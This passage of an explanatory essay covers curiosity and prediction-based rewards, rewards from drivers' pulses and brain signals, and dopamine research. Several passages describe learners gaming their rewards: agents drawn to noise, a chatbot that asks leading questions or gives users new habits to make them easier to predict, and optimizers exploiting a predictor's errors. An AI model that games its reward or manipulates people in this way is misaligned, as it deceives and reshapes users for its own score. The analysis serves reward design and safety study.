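A learner rewarded for prediction error finds the toy and the static equally attractive at first, but the toy's reward shrinks with each visit and the static's does not, so the learner ends up watching static. A learner rewarded for accuracy watches the wall. It could eventually predict the toy almost as well as the wall, but it would lose about 2 points while learning and gain nothing in return.

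Only the learning-progress reward favors the toy. It gives 0.5 on the first visit, 0.25 on the second and 0.125 on the third. The total cannot exceed 1, the learner's initial error, so the learner soon has a reason to look for another toy.

### The noisy television

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the attraction of static in 1991, soon after researchers began rewarding machines for prediction errors. They now call it the "noisy TV" problem. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, state it exactly. They measure the error on an observation as −log p, where p is the probability that the learner gave it, and show that for an ideal learner

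average error = information gained about the world + unavoidable randomness

Two coins illustrate the formula. The first has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the second is fair. Before the first toss of either coin, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.5, so its error is −log₂ 0.5, or 1 bit. With the first coin, that bit is all information, because one toss shows whether the coin has two heads or two tails, and the learner can then predict every later toss. With the fair coin, the bit is all randomness, and the learner's error is 1 bit on every later toss too. A learner rewarded for its error therefore gets the same reward for the first toss of either coin, but only the fair coin keeps producing reward after that.

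Learning progress differs between the two coins. After the first toss, the learner would have given the first coin's result a probability of 1 instead of 0.5, an improvement of 1 bit. It would still have given the fair coin's result a probability of 0.5, so the improvement is 0.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested the thought experiment by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed the agents' progress toward the maze's goal, although in long runs some of them eventually reached it consistently. The researchers add that this can happen without true randomness. If a learner is too simple to predict something, or can't see what controls it, its prediction error will stay high and it will keep returning to it.

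An agent can ignore some unpredictable distractions, such as a television flickering in the corner, by predicting only those features of its surroundings that depend on its own actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how this failed once the agent had a remote control, because its actions then changed the channel, which was still random. Another approach is to reward visits to rarely seen situations. Agents rewarded this way reliably avoided the television in small grid worlds, but visit counts provide little information where almost every situation is new.

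The language-model experiment by Sun and colleagues avoids one version of the problem, because nothing random happens after the model chooses a token. The small network may still be unable to predict the resulting hidden state, so some strange tokens could keep earning a reward. The reward model's score limits how much the language model can gain from them.

### The dark room

The accuracy reward has the opposite problem. A learner that avoids surprise could shut itself in a dark, silent room, where it would predict everything correctly. Critics first raised this "dark room" objection against the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which holds that living things act to keep their surprise low over time. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who grants that a dark room would reduce surprise but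 objects that there is more to life than that.

Defenders reply that critics have misunderstood what the theory means by surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how varied an animal's experiences are (H[S]) from how surprising they are under a particular model of the world (H[S|m]). Evolution has given animals a model in which they are fed, watered and moving about. A dark room would therefore be very surprising to a person stuck in it, even if nothing there ever changed. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same argument and adds that a bat might expect to be there.

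If an animal acts to minimize surprise, its inborn expectations serve as a reward function. Suppose its inborn model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. Its surprise, −ln p, is then about 0.11 when it is fed and 2.30 when it is hungry. The animal will look for food to minimize surprise, just as it would if it had an ordinary reward of −0.11 for being fed and −2.30 for being hungry.

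The reply therefore defends the theory by giving up the simplicity that made prediction attractive as a reward. A designer has to choose the expectations, much as they would otherwise choose the drives. The animal also must not update these expectations as it does other beliefs, or a long spell of hunger would teach it to expect hunger, and hunger would stop being surprising.

According to a later version of the reply, an agent leaves the dark room because it is optimistic about finding information and other benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent whose model favored darkness would stay in the room with just as much "optimism".

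### Learning progress and its difficulties

Learning progress avoids both traps in the three rooms, but a real learner has to estimate it. Prediction errors on static vary by chance, so a few lucky guesses can look like improvement. Scoring observations this way also takes extra computation, because at every step the learner has to update its model, predict the same observation again and compare the two predictions.

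Elmoznino and colleagues looked for a method that takes less computation. A trained sequence model, such as a language model, can adapt to new information in its input without changing its parameters. They use such a model to predict all the later observations twice, once with a given observation in its input and once with that observation hidden. The reward for making the observation is how much including it improves those predictions.

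This method works well when the result of an action depends only on fixed facts about the world, as in choosing which experiment to run next. In such settings, it trained agents to explore optimally. It can go wrong when one situation leads to another. Seeing where a randomly moving ball is now helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even if the learner already knows everything about how the ball moves. The observation then earns a reward although it has taught the learner nothing lasting. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, in general, no finite calculation from this kind of model's predictions can give an unbiased measure of the information gained.

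A learning-progress reward can also give a learner a reason to forget. In the three-room example, a learner that lost its knowledge of the toy every night could collect about 1 point every day by relearning it. The designer could subtract a point for the forgetting, just as a designer of homeostatic rewards has to subtract for growing hunger as well as add for meals. But that requires testing the learner on things it has already mastered.

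Gershman proposes a related rule for choosing goals, based on reward prediction errors instead of errors about observations. The agent picks the goal from which it expects the largest total of future errors, with good surprises counting as positive and bad ones as negative. If its value estimates stay fixed while it adds up the errors, the total comes to

actual value − estimated value

Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of getting through a maze but estimates its chance at 0.2. The maze is worth 0.7 as a goal, the difference between the two. Once the agent has learned that its chance is 0.9, the maze is worth 0, and the agent moves on. A maze that it correctly considers impossible is also worth 0.

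This is similar to using prediction error as the reward, which gives a learner an incentive to keep its expectations low. Gershman argues that the rule is hard to cheat because an agent that slowed its own learning would gain less value. That loss deters the agent only if value also counts directly, as in a version that combines the two. Gershman has not yet turned the idea into a practical algorithm.

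### Predicting other people

People are harder to predict than toys, and an observer can learn a lot from their choices and the outcomes. The brain seems to register errors in predicting both. In *Neural mechanisms of observational learning* (Burke, Tobler and colleagues, 2010), 21 people chose repeatedly between two abstract pictures while a scanner recorded their brain activity. One picture led to a good outcome 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. Before some choices, participants could watch another player choose between the same pictures. In one condition they saw only the other player's choice, and in another they also saw the result.

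The researchers distinguished errors in predicting the other person's choice from errors in predicting that person's outcome. If the observer gives the other player an 80 percent chance of choosing the left picture, the choice error is 0.2 if the player chooses left and 0.8 if the player chooses right. This error has no sign, since a choice isn't good or bad in itself. The outcome error does have a sign, so if the observer expects a good outcome with a probability of 0.8, a good outcome gives an error of +0.2 and a bad one −0.8.

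Errors about choices correlated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the side of the front of the brain. Errors about outcomes correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, lower down and near the middle. Activity in the ventral striatum rises with a person's own reward prediction errors, but here it was higher when the other player did worse than expected. The outcome signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was statistically the weakest of the three.

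Participants made the most correct choices when they could see both the other player's choices and the results. They copied the other player 66 percent of the time when they saw only the choices, compared with 41 percent when they also saw the results.

Later research has found prediction errors about other people in many more brain areas. *Social learning through prediction error in the brain* (Joiner, Piva and colleagues, 2017) lists six areas of the cortex for errors about others' rewards alone. It also describes a study in which rats released more dopamine in the ventral striatum when another rat received a reward than when the reward went to an empty box, though less than for their own reward. In monkeys, striatal neurons responded to another monkey's actions but not to its rewards. Joiner and colleagues note that some researchers interpret such signals, especially in the cortex, as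 responses to anything unexpected or important.

These findings are good evidence that brains correct their predictions about other people, but not that being right about other people is rewarding. In the experiment by Burke and colleagues, participants earned money for their own choices, and watching the other player helped them choose. The extra dopamine in the rats looks more like a response to the other rat's good fortune than to a successful prediction. Low and colleagues tested whether correctly predicting a stranger's reaction raised people's self-esteem and found no sign that it did.

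Curiosity alone may not be enough to make a learner interested in others. *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) simulated two agents moving around a circle. An agent received a buzz when it crossed its partner, but also when it crossed a stationary object or a "shadow" that moved along with its partner at a fixed distance. Both agents received a buzz only when they met directly.

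Each agent predicted, with confidence p, whether the next step would bring a buzz. The curiosity reward was 1 − p for a correct prediction and pⁿ for a wrong one. If n is 2, for example, a correct prediction made with 60 percent confidence earns 0.4, and a wrong one made with 90 percent confidence earns 0.81. The reward thus favors situations in which the agent is confident but can still be wrong.

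The agents strongly preferred each other to a stationary object only briefly, early in training, even though a partner might be expected to provide more such surprises. The researchers explain that every predictor has weaknesses, which an agent can learn to exploit with any object, for instance by stepping on and off it. Agents came to prefer their partners when the researchers instead rewarded them for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced, because those rewards are hard to get from an object.

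### A chatbot rewarded for learning about its user

Designers can also reward curiosity about people. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reward a chatbot for improving its model of the person it is talking to. Chatbots are usually trained on ratings of conversation quality, and a chatbot can get a decent score by treating everyone alike. The added reward encourages it to learn how each user differs from others.

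In their example, a chatbot is about to teach a lesson on the respiratory system. Some users prefer hands-on activities and others prefer stories. An ordinary chatbot starts with a hands-on activity. The curious chatbot asks how the user likes to learn, and the user answers that stories work best. Its user model assigned each preference a probability of 50 percent before the answer, and assigns 90 percent to stories and 10 percent to activities afterwards.

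The update can be understood through Bayes's rule, which multiplies each type's earlier probability by the chance that such a user would give this answer. If 90 percent of story lovers and 10 percent of activity lovers would give it, the new probability of stories is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The reward for each turn is the improvement in the user model. It can take the form of the potential-based shaping described earlier:

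reward for a turn = γΦ(new belief) − Φ(old belief)

Here Φ is a score for a belief, such as the probability it gives to the user's true type. With γ at 1 and a user who prefers stories, the turn earns 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The chatbot receives this immediately, so training can credit the question that produced the answer. Over a conversation, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting one. If the designer set the final score to zero, the total would be the same whatever the chatbot learned, and the reward would only speed up training. If the final score is kept, the chatbot also has a lasting incentive to understand the user.

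Wan and colleagues tested the method on conversations that led to a recommendation and on lessons for users with different learning styles. In the recommendation conversations, it significantly improved how well the chatbot adapted to each user. In the lessons, the chatbot adapted its teaching and generalized better than one trained only in the usual way. The method did not lower the quality of the conversations.

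The effect of rewarding prediction depends largely on how the designer scores beliefs. A grounded reward uses the user's true type, while an ungrounded reward depends only on how certain the user model is. A differential reward equals the change in the score, while a non-differential reward equals the score itself on every turn. Suppose that a user prefers hands-on activities but is too polite to disagree. An open question would reveal the preference, but a leading question ("You'd love a story, wouldn't you?") would get a yes. Either way, the user model becomes 90 percent certain after one turn and stays there for the rest of a ten-turn conversation. Its uncertainty, which the table gives in bits, falls from 1 to 0.47.

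| Reward | Total after an open question | Total after a leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded, differential: rise in the true type's probability | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Grounded, non-differential: the true type's probability on every turn | 9 | 1 |
| Ungrounded, differential: fall in uncertainty | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ungrounded, non-differential: 1 minus the uncertainty on every turn | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The grounded rewards are higher for the open question. The ungrounded ones are the same for open and leading questions, and would be higher for leading questions if those produced firmer answers. The non-differential rewards are also flawed, because they continue after the chatbot has nothing more to learn, so a twenty-turn conversation would receive about twice as much reward as a ten-turn one.

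A grounded, differential reward looks like the best of the four, but it requires knowing the user's true type. This is easy with simulated users, because the designer can assign each one a type before the conversation starts. Real users have no assigned type. A developer could ask them afterwards what they prefer or watch what they choose, but by then the conversation may have changed their preferences.

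### Fixed targets and targets the learner can influence

An accuracy reward is much safer when the learner can't affect what it predicts. Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives language models such a reward. The model writes out some reasoning and then names the one token it expects next, instead of giving every possible token a probability. It makes eight attempts at each position, and an attempt earns 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

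Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the text of 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, using only the tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. The trained model was right 23.75 percent of the time on the hardest tokens in unseen problems. The original model was right 20.43 percent of the time when it predicted the token directly, but only 1.41 percent when it reasoned first, so it had to learn how to reason about this unusual task.

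The training also helped with ordinary questions. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent. On a set of 200 questions with checkable answers, the trained model scored 56.3 percent and the original 51.2, a difference of about ten questions. When Dong and colleagues instead continued the usual training on the same mathematics text, the score on this set fell to 10.7 percent. Prediction with reasoning was clearly better for this model than prediction without it, though part of the trained model's advantage over the original may come from the extra practice in mathematics.

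Dong and colleagues argue that the reward leaves little room for reward hacking, because a simple rule compares each prediction with the real text. It matters more that the text already exists and that the researchers choose which positions the model predicts. The model can't edit the next token to match its guess or move to an easier passage. Because it can't choose its input, the dark-room and noisy-television problems don't arise.

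The reward favors always naming the most likely token, whereas the usual training favors accurate probabilities for all possible tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. A model that always names the first gets an average reward of 0.4, while one that names each in proportion to its probability gets 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. But once a model always names the most likely token, it can get more reward only by predicting the next token better.

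A conversation offers another way. Suppose a chatbot has to predict whether a person will say yes, and its accuracy reward is 1 minus the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. If the true probability of a yes is p, the best prediction is p itself, and it earns on average

1 − p(1 − p)

With existing text, the learner can only try to bring its prediction closer to p, but in a conversation its own words can also change p. If an open question has a 50 percent chance of a yes, a perfect predictor earns 0.75. If a leading question raises the chance to 95 percent, the same predictor earns 0.9525. It earns more because the leading question made the person easier to predict, even though it knows the person no better than before.

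A learner can also make itself more predictable. A language model rewarded for predicting its own next words could repeat one phrase forever. Fernando and colleagues point out a similar problem in an earlier design that gave two agents an outside reward plus a reward for behaving alike. Without the outside reward, both agents could get the maximum reward by doing nothing.

The other two rewards create different incentives. An error reward is highest when p is 0.5, so it gives a chatbot an incentive to keep people unpredictable. A learning-progress reward rewards a chatbot for learning something new about a person. If the person's traits are fixed, the rewards stop once the chatbot has learned them. If the chatbot can change those traits, it can keep getting rewards by giving the person new habits and learning each one. A grounded reward doesn't prevent this if the designer keeps updating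 the record of what the person is like.

Influence can also be beneficial. A good teacher makes a student's answers more predictable by helping the student get them right. In another of Fernando and colleagues' simulations, only one agent knew which half of the circle its partner should be in, and only that agent earned points when the partner was there. With rewards for mutual influence, it learned to guide its partner to the correct half. Without those rewards, the partner had no reason to cooperate. The same ability could be used to teach or to manipulate, and the influence reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

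A designer can remove much of the danger by fixing the target before the learner acts, for example by having users record their preferences before a conversation begins. Another approach is to train a predictor on what happens but use a different reward to determine the machine's actions, so that the predictor has no control over what it will have to predict. Reward models work this way when developers train them on ratings that people have already given, and so do the thought assessors in Byrnes's model. Both arrangements use prediction errors as corrections, and the machine still needs a separate goal.

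A reward signal has to reflect whether an outcome is good, which a reward for accuracy leaves out. If a person has a 95 percent chance of smiling at a remark, a predictor that knows the odds exactly earns 0.9525 on average for making it, and it earns the same for a remark with a 5 percent chance of a smile.

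## The view that people's reactions should be the reward

Another option is to reward a machine for people's reactions, with a high reward for a smile and a low one for a wince. The reward models used to train today's chatbots are an example, since they predict people's ratings. Some researchers would skip the ratings and infer people's evaluations from their bodily responses and brain activity.

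Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, distinguish explicit feedback (such as a button press) and implicit feedback (such as a facial expression) from "intrinsic" feedback, which comes from signals the body produces automatically. People can give intrinsic feedback without stopping to think about it, even if they cannot speak or press a button. The signals are also continuous, while many tasks provide a reward only at the end.

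These reactions can also keep up with a fast machine. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to press one key when a program in a maze moved correctly and another when it moved wrongly. Even after the researchers removed trials with few responses, the workers correctly labeled only 53 percent of the wrong moves when the program moved every 1.5 seconds, and 22 percent when it moved every half second. Using scalp electrodes on twelve other people, the researchers detected an average of 73 percent of the wrong moves in a maze at the slower speed. The comparison probably overstates the electrodes' advantage, since volunteers in a laboratory may pay more attention than online workers.

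### A car that learns from drivers' pulses

Bodily signals can also warn of an accident. When people are frightened, their bodies divert blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, which weakens the pulse in the fingertips. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, recorded this pulse while four people each drove for about 20 minutes through a simulated maze of walls and ramps. When one driver hit a wall while swerving around an obstacle, the pulse had begun to weaken before the impact, whereas a reward for avoiding collisions would not have changed until the car hit the wall.

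McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, on a scale from 0 (most tense) to 1 (calmest). They used the first three-quarters of the recordings for training, about 76,000 video frames, and the rest for testing. The network's typical error on the test frames was about 0.12, compared with 0.33 for random guesses. They also trained a separate network on each driver's data. For the experiments with a simulated car, they used one of these, which had a typical error of about 0.19. The car's reward was

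λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

The weight λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. Suppose the task is to drive fast, and the task reward is 0 for parking and 1 for driving. Suppose also that the predicted pulse strength is 0.9 when the car is parked and 0.6 when it is moving.

| λ | Reward per step when parked | Reward per step when driving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pulse only) | **0.9** | 0.6 |
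| 0.25 | 0.675 | **0.7** |
| 1 (task only) | 0 | **1** |

The real experiment gave similar results. With a low λ, the car soon learned to avoid collisions but hardly moved. Intermediate values such as 0.25 worked best. In three tasks (driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal), cars trained on a mixed reward learned faster than cars trained on either part alone.

To test whether the network had only learned to estimate the distance to the nearest wall, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the predicted pulse with a reward for keeping away from walls. In the speed task, the car with the pulse reward drove better and lasted longer before crashing than the car with the wall reward. They suggest that the network had also learned to recognize other dangers, such as turning sharply at high speed.

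They also tried a version in which the pulse supplied the whole reward in the first episode, half in the second, a third in the third, and so on. This car went longer between collisions than one with a fixed mixture. The driver's fear was most useful early on, before the car had learned to drive, and did not have to remain part of the reward.

### Agents that learn from the brain's response to mistakes

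A person's pulse indicates tension but not which action caused it. Scalp electrodes can detect a more specific signal called the error-related potential, a brief dip and rise in voltage within about half a second of someone noticing a mistake.

Xu and colleagues recorded this signal from five people as they watched a program play three simple games. They scored a decoder by how often it rated a random mistake as more likely to be a mistake than a random correct move. Guessing would score 0.5. The decoder scored 0.77 when the program moved a cursor to a target, 0.83 when it caught a falling egg and 0.89 in a maze.

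Decoding of this quality still produces many false alarms. In the maze recordings from twelve people, the researchers correctly classified 73 percent of wrong moves and 70 percent of right ones. If a program made 20 wrong moves in 100, the decoder would flag about 15 of them, along with 24 of the 80 correct moves, so most of the penalties would be undeserved. The program could still learn, because a wrong move would bring a penalty 73 percent of the time and a correct one only 30 percent.

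At first, the researchers used the observer's response to every move during training, which took an average of about 2,070 responses per person. A later method needed about 506. Each observer watched 20 sample games before training began, and the researchers used the decoded responses to build a reward function to replace the observer. They assumed that the observer usually, but not always, favors the better move, so that one wrong label would have little effect. They also reduced the weight of this reward during training, from 3 at the start to about 1.1 after 80 games and 0.15 after 240. The program learned to solve the maze about 2.25 times as fast as it did without feedback.

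Later experiments moved from grid games to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, report that late in training the arm succeeded 39 percent of the time with a reward based on error potentials. It never succeeded when it was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, and it succeeded 54 percent of the time with a detailed reward the researchers designed by hand.

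However, the researchers replayed brain recordings from a public dataset, in which twelve people had watched a different robot. They say they streamed the recordings to the decoder, but not how they matched each recording to what the simulated arm was doing. Without that matching, the feedback would carry no information about which of the arm's actions were mistakes. The result is therefore weak evidence that people's reactions can train a robot.

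Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used the same dataset in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* to test how much weight the feedback should have. The success rate rose from 22 percent without feedback to 37 percent at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14 percent at 0.5. The heaviest weight also produced the fewest collisions, so the arm had apparently become too cautious, like the car that hardly moved. But Kim (2025), in a master's thesis on the earlier setup titled *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, found that the heaviest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. The two setups differed in training length and reward formula, and results varied widely from run to run, so neither experiment establishes a good weight for general use.

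### A car that predicts drivers' brain responses

Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, combine the two approaches. Like McDuff and Kapoor, they train a network to predict a driver's reaction from the view of the road, so nobody has to wear electrodes while the car learns. But the reaction it predicts is a brain response called the P3, a rise in voltage 300 to 500 milliseconds after something unexpected happens.

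They recruited 32 people to drive in a virtual-reality simulator and analyzed the data from 20, excluding those who felt motion sick or did not engage enough with the task. In the main scenario, the driver followed a car that kept braking without warning. The network learned to predict from a short sequence of simplified images whether the driver's response would be strong or weak. It was right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

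The self-driving car then lost up to 1 point per step, in proportion to the predicted probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each step at a near standstill, which removed the incentive to park. It received a reward for keeping a good distance from the car in front. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.9 close behind another car and 0.2 farther back. The car would lose 7 more points over ten steps of following closely than over ten steps farther back, which gives it an incentive to slow down before any collision.

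The table gives driving scores out of 100, which combine the share of the route completed with deductions for collisions. Each figure is an average over five trained cars, followed by the spread.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn across traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Learning that starts from imitating human drivers | 55 ± 29 | 29 ± 3 |
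| Reward model trained on ratings | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted brain response improved greatly on ordinary reinforcement learning in the braking scenario. Its lead over ratings is much less certain, because the results varied widely and there were only five cars per method. The ratings came from three people, who compared 2,000 pairs of two-second clips in about ten hours.

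### Images and videos designed to excite the brain

A self-driving car can affect people's predicted reactions only by driving differently, while a system that makes pictures can change every detail of what people see. McDuff and Kapoor mention an early example from 2018, in which researchers trained a sketch generator on people's smiles. Its drawings then got more positive facial expressions from a separate group.

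More recent systems aim at activity in chosen parts of the brain. Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, start from scans of eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs. The scanner measured blood flow, which rises where neurons are more active. Their system then works as follows:

1. It converts a starting picture, such as a photo of a cat, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture's content.
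2. A predictive model, trained on one person's scans, estimates how strongly each small piece of that person's brain would respond.
3. The system reduces these estimates to a single score, such as the average predicted response in a region that is sensitive to faces.
4. It changes the embedding slightly in whichever direction raises the score, and repeats the process from step 2 several hundred times.
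5. An image generator turns the embedding into a new picture.

The score works like a reward based on predicted reactions, but the generator doesn't learn from it. Only the embedding changes, and the search starts again for each picture.

Starting from the same photo of a cat, the system produced faces for the face region, buildings and landscapes for a region sensitive to places, and letter-like shapes for one sensitive to words. It could also target two regions at once. It produced faces among buildings when raising the predicted response of both the face and place regions, and faces on a plain background when raising the face region's response and lowering the place region's. A second predictive model, not used in the search, also predicted that the responses would change as intended. Chen and colleagues did not test these visual-cortex pictures on people in a scanner.

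In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) tested similar pictures on real brains. They started with random noise and adjusted the image itself to raise the predicted response of one of five visual regions, then showed the results to two people in a scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded most strongly to the pictures designed for them, but the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one region for the other. Pictures designed from the predicted responses of four people also worked on four other people, with significant differences in three regions.

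Chen and colleagues did scan people, and they chose a harder target, the amygdala, which is involved in emotion and is not mainly a visual area. They took 65 photos with predicted responses near zero and made two altered versions of each, one to raise the predicted response and one to lower it. The raised versions mostly showed faces with strong expressions, and the lowered ones showed buildings and vehicles without people. Six new participants saw all these pictures and the natural photos with the highest and lowest predicted responses.

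The pictures designed to excite the amygdala excited it more than the neutral photos did, but no more than the best natural photos, which the researchers had picked from a collection of 72,000. The pictures designed to calm the amygdala did not produce a significantly lower response than the neutral photos, but the natural photos chosen for this purpose did.

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video with a search modeled on evolution. The system begins with 20 text prompts, each a list of features such as subject, lighting and camera movement. It generates a picture from each prompt, scores it by the predicted response of a brain region, and keeps the best 30 percent as parents. New prompts combine features from two parents, with some random changes. After 400 evaluations of still pictures, the system animates the best one and searches another 200 times for the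 movement that raises the score most.

Movement raised the predicted responses, which were higher for videos than for their first frames, especially in a region that is sensitive to motion. In one test, every video had to begin with the same two stacked discs of modeling clay. The discs developed face-like features and began to move in coordination when the target was a region involved in social perception, but mostly slid and swung about when the target was the motion region.

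NEvo's results are all predictions. The model that guided the search also produced the reported scores, so any fault in it would have affected both the search and the scores. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may partly reflect the model's biases and call for tests on people.

### Excitement, worth and the optimizer

A strong reaction doesn't necessarily mean that something is good or bad. Poole and Lee associate the P3 with surprise and attention, so either an unexpected gift or a braking car could produce one. Zhuang and colleagues found that the P3 was much larger when drivers had to brake than when a computer braked for them, which suggests that it also reflects effort. Penalizing the P3 makes sense on a road where most surprises are dangerous, but elsewhere it could teach a machine to avoid anything new or demanding. Amygdala activity is just as ambiguous, since the pictures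 designed to excite the amygdala included smiling faces.

Xu and colleagues reply that error potentials are more suitable than other brain signals because people produce them in response to many kinds of mistakes, whether seen, heard or felt. This brings the signal closer to an evaluation, but it is still only the observer's opinion, and someone who doesn't understand a clever move may well react to it as a mistake. Some mistakes are also easier to detect from the signal than others. The researchers correctly classified 77 percent of the moves to a wrong square and 72 percent of the failures to move, and the five mistakes they detected most reliably were all wrong moves. A machine trained this way would be penalized more consistently for doing the wrong thing than for doing nothing.

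McDuff and Kapoor accept that emotions sometimes lead to bad decisions, and they propose combining bodily signals with a reward for the task. The combination keeps the car moving, but someone still has to define the task and decide how much a driver's fear should count.

People also differ in how well their reactions can be detected or predicted. In the maze experiment, the share of wrong moves that the researchers could detect ranged from 60 to 80 percent across the twelve people. Adeli, Minni and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses*, tested several methods of predicting how people's visual areas respond to photographs. After allowing for random variation in the scans, their best method explained 65 percent of the differences in response for one person and 45 percent for another.

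Researchers often deal with this by pooling data across people. Chen and colleagues averaged the predictions of models of eight people to design pictures for strangers, and McDuff and Kapoor got similar results whichever driver's pulse they used. Pooling works for reactions that most people share, but someone who enjoys what frightens everyone else would get a machine that avoids what that person enjoys.

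Predictors also do worse in unfamiliar situations. Xu and colleagues' decoder scored 0.89 in the maze after training there, 0.81 after training on the egg game and 0.69 after training on the cursor game. Zhuang and colleagues say their network works only for its training scenario, but they expect larger datasets to produce a more general network.

An optimizer makes such errors worse because it searches for the highest prediction, and a prediction can be high because it is wrong. Suppose 1,000 pictures would all produce the same response, 1.0, and the predictor's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest prediction will typically be about 1.65, so the optimizer will seem to have found a picture 65 percent more exciting than average, even though all the pictures are equally exciting. A search that can invent new pictures has even more opportunities to find the predictor's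 mistakes.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system may exploit errors of this kind. Their second predictive model offers some protection, since a picture may cause an error in only one of the models. But both models were trained on scans of the same eight people, so they could share some errors. Measuring real reactions is a better check, but it requires the human effort that predicted rewards are meant to avoid. To test the pictures for the amygdala, each of the six participants lay in a scanner for 650 viewings.

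## Does dopamine carry a reward prediction error?

Engineers can use the prediction error formula for its mathematics, because it works whether or not the brain uses it. But the argument that a machine should learn in a certain way because dopamine teaches the brain that way depends on being right about dopamine, and neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine does. If an account of dopamine is mistaken, a design that copies it will include the same mistake.

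### A subtraction built into the circuit

The standard account dates from 1997 and rests largely on the match between the formula and recordings of dopamine neurons. Drug experiments also support it. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) describes one in which people given levodopa, which is thought to increase dopamine signaling, won more money in a learning task than people given haloperidol, which blocks dopamine.

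The best recent support comes from Malcolm Campbell, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues at Harvard, who looked for the neurons that compute the error. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reported their results in June. Food and water trigger learning all over the brain, so the team replaced them with light. They gave dopamine neurons in mice a light-sensitive protein, so that shining light into the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, would release dopamine there. A burst of light followed one odor in 75 percent of trials and never followed a second odor.

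Over many days, the mice developed the classic signs of a prediction error. The first odor began to trigger dopamine release, the light triggered less when the mice could expect it, and dopamine dipped when the expected light didn't come. The odor response and the dip were both small, about 5 percent of the response to unexpected water. A class of striatal neurons called D1 cells also came to respond more strongly to the odor that preceded the light, as a value estimate should.

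The researchers then used light to activate D1 cells in untrained mice and measured the effect on dopamine. They tried seven patterns, including activity that rose gradually and stopped, and activity that started high and faded. If the circuit computes γV(next) − V(now), these two patterns should affect dopamine very differently. The table shows the predicted effects for γ = 0.9.

| D1 activity, step by step | Predicted change in dopamine at each step |
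|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 0 | +0.9, +0.8, +0.7, −3 |
| 0 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 0 | +2.7, −1.2, −1.1, −1 |

Dopamine in the mice followed both patterns. It rose modestly during the upward ramp and dropped sharply at its end, while the downward ramp produced a burst and then a long dip.

*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* uses these results to rule out several other explanations. The mice had no training, so they hadn't learned the subtraction. The D1 cells' activity followed the light, so the subtraction must happen downstream of them. The subtraction also appeared in the dopamine neurons' firing, so it can't arise only where their fibers release dopamine. Mice whose D1 cells carried a protein that doesn't respond to light showed no dopamine response, so the other mice weren't just reacting to seeing the light. A model that tracked only the rate of change, with γ fixed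 at 1, fitted worse than one with discounting. The best estimate of γ was about 0.53 per second, so a reward two seconds away would count for about 28% of its full value.

The team also tested thirsty mice with real water. When they silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug, dopamine neurons responded less to an odor that signaled water and much more to the water itself. Their response to water that came without a signal didn't change. The drug seems to have removed the expectation that the neurons normally subtract from the reward.

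These experiments are strong evidence that the brain can compute a temporal-difference error, but not that all dopamine signals are such errors. Kauê Costa, a psychologist who was not involved, told Mesa that the case would be stronger if the stimulation changed the animals' choices, not just their facial movements. Uchida agreed that other mechanisms also support reward learning.

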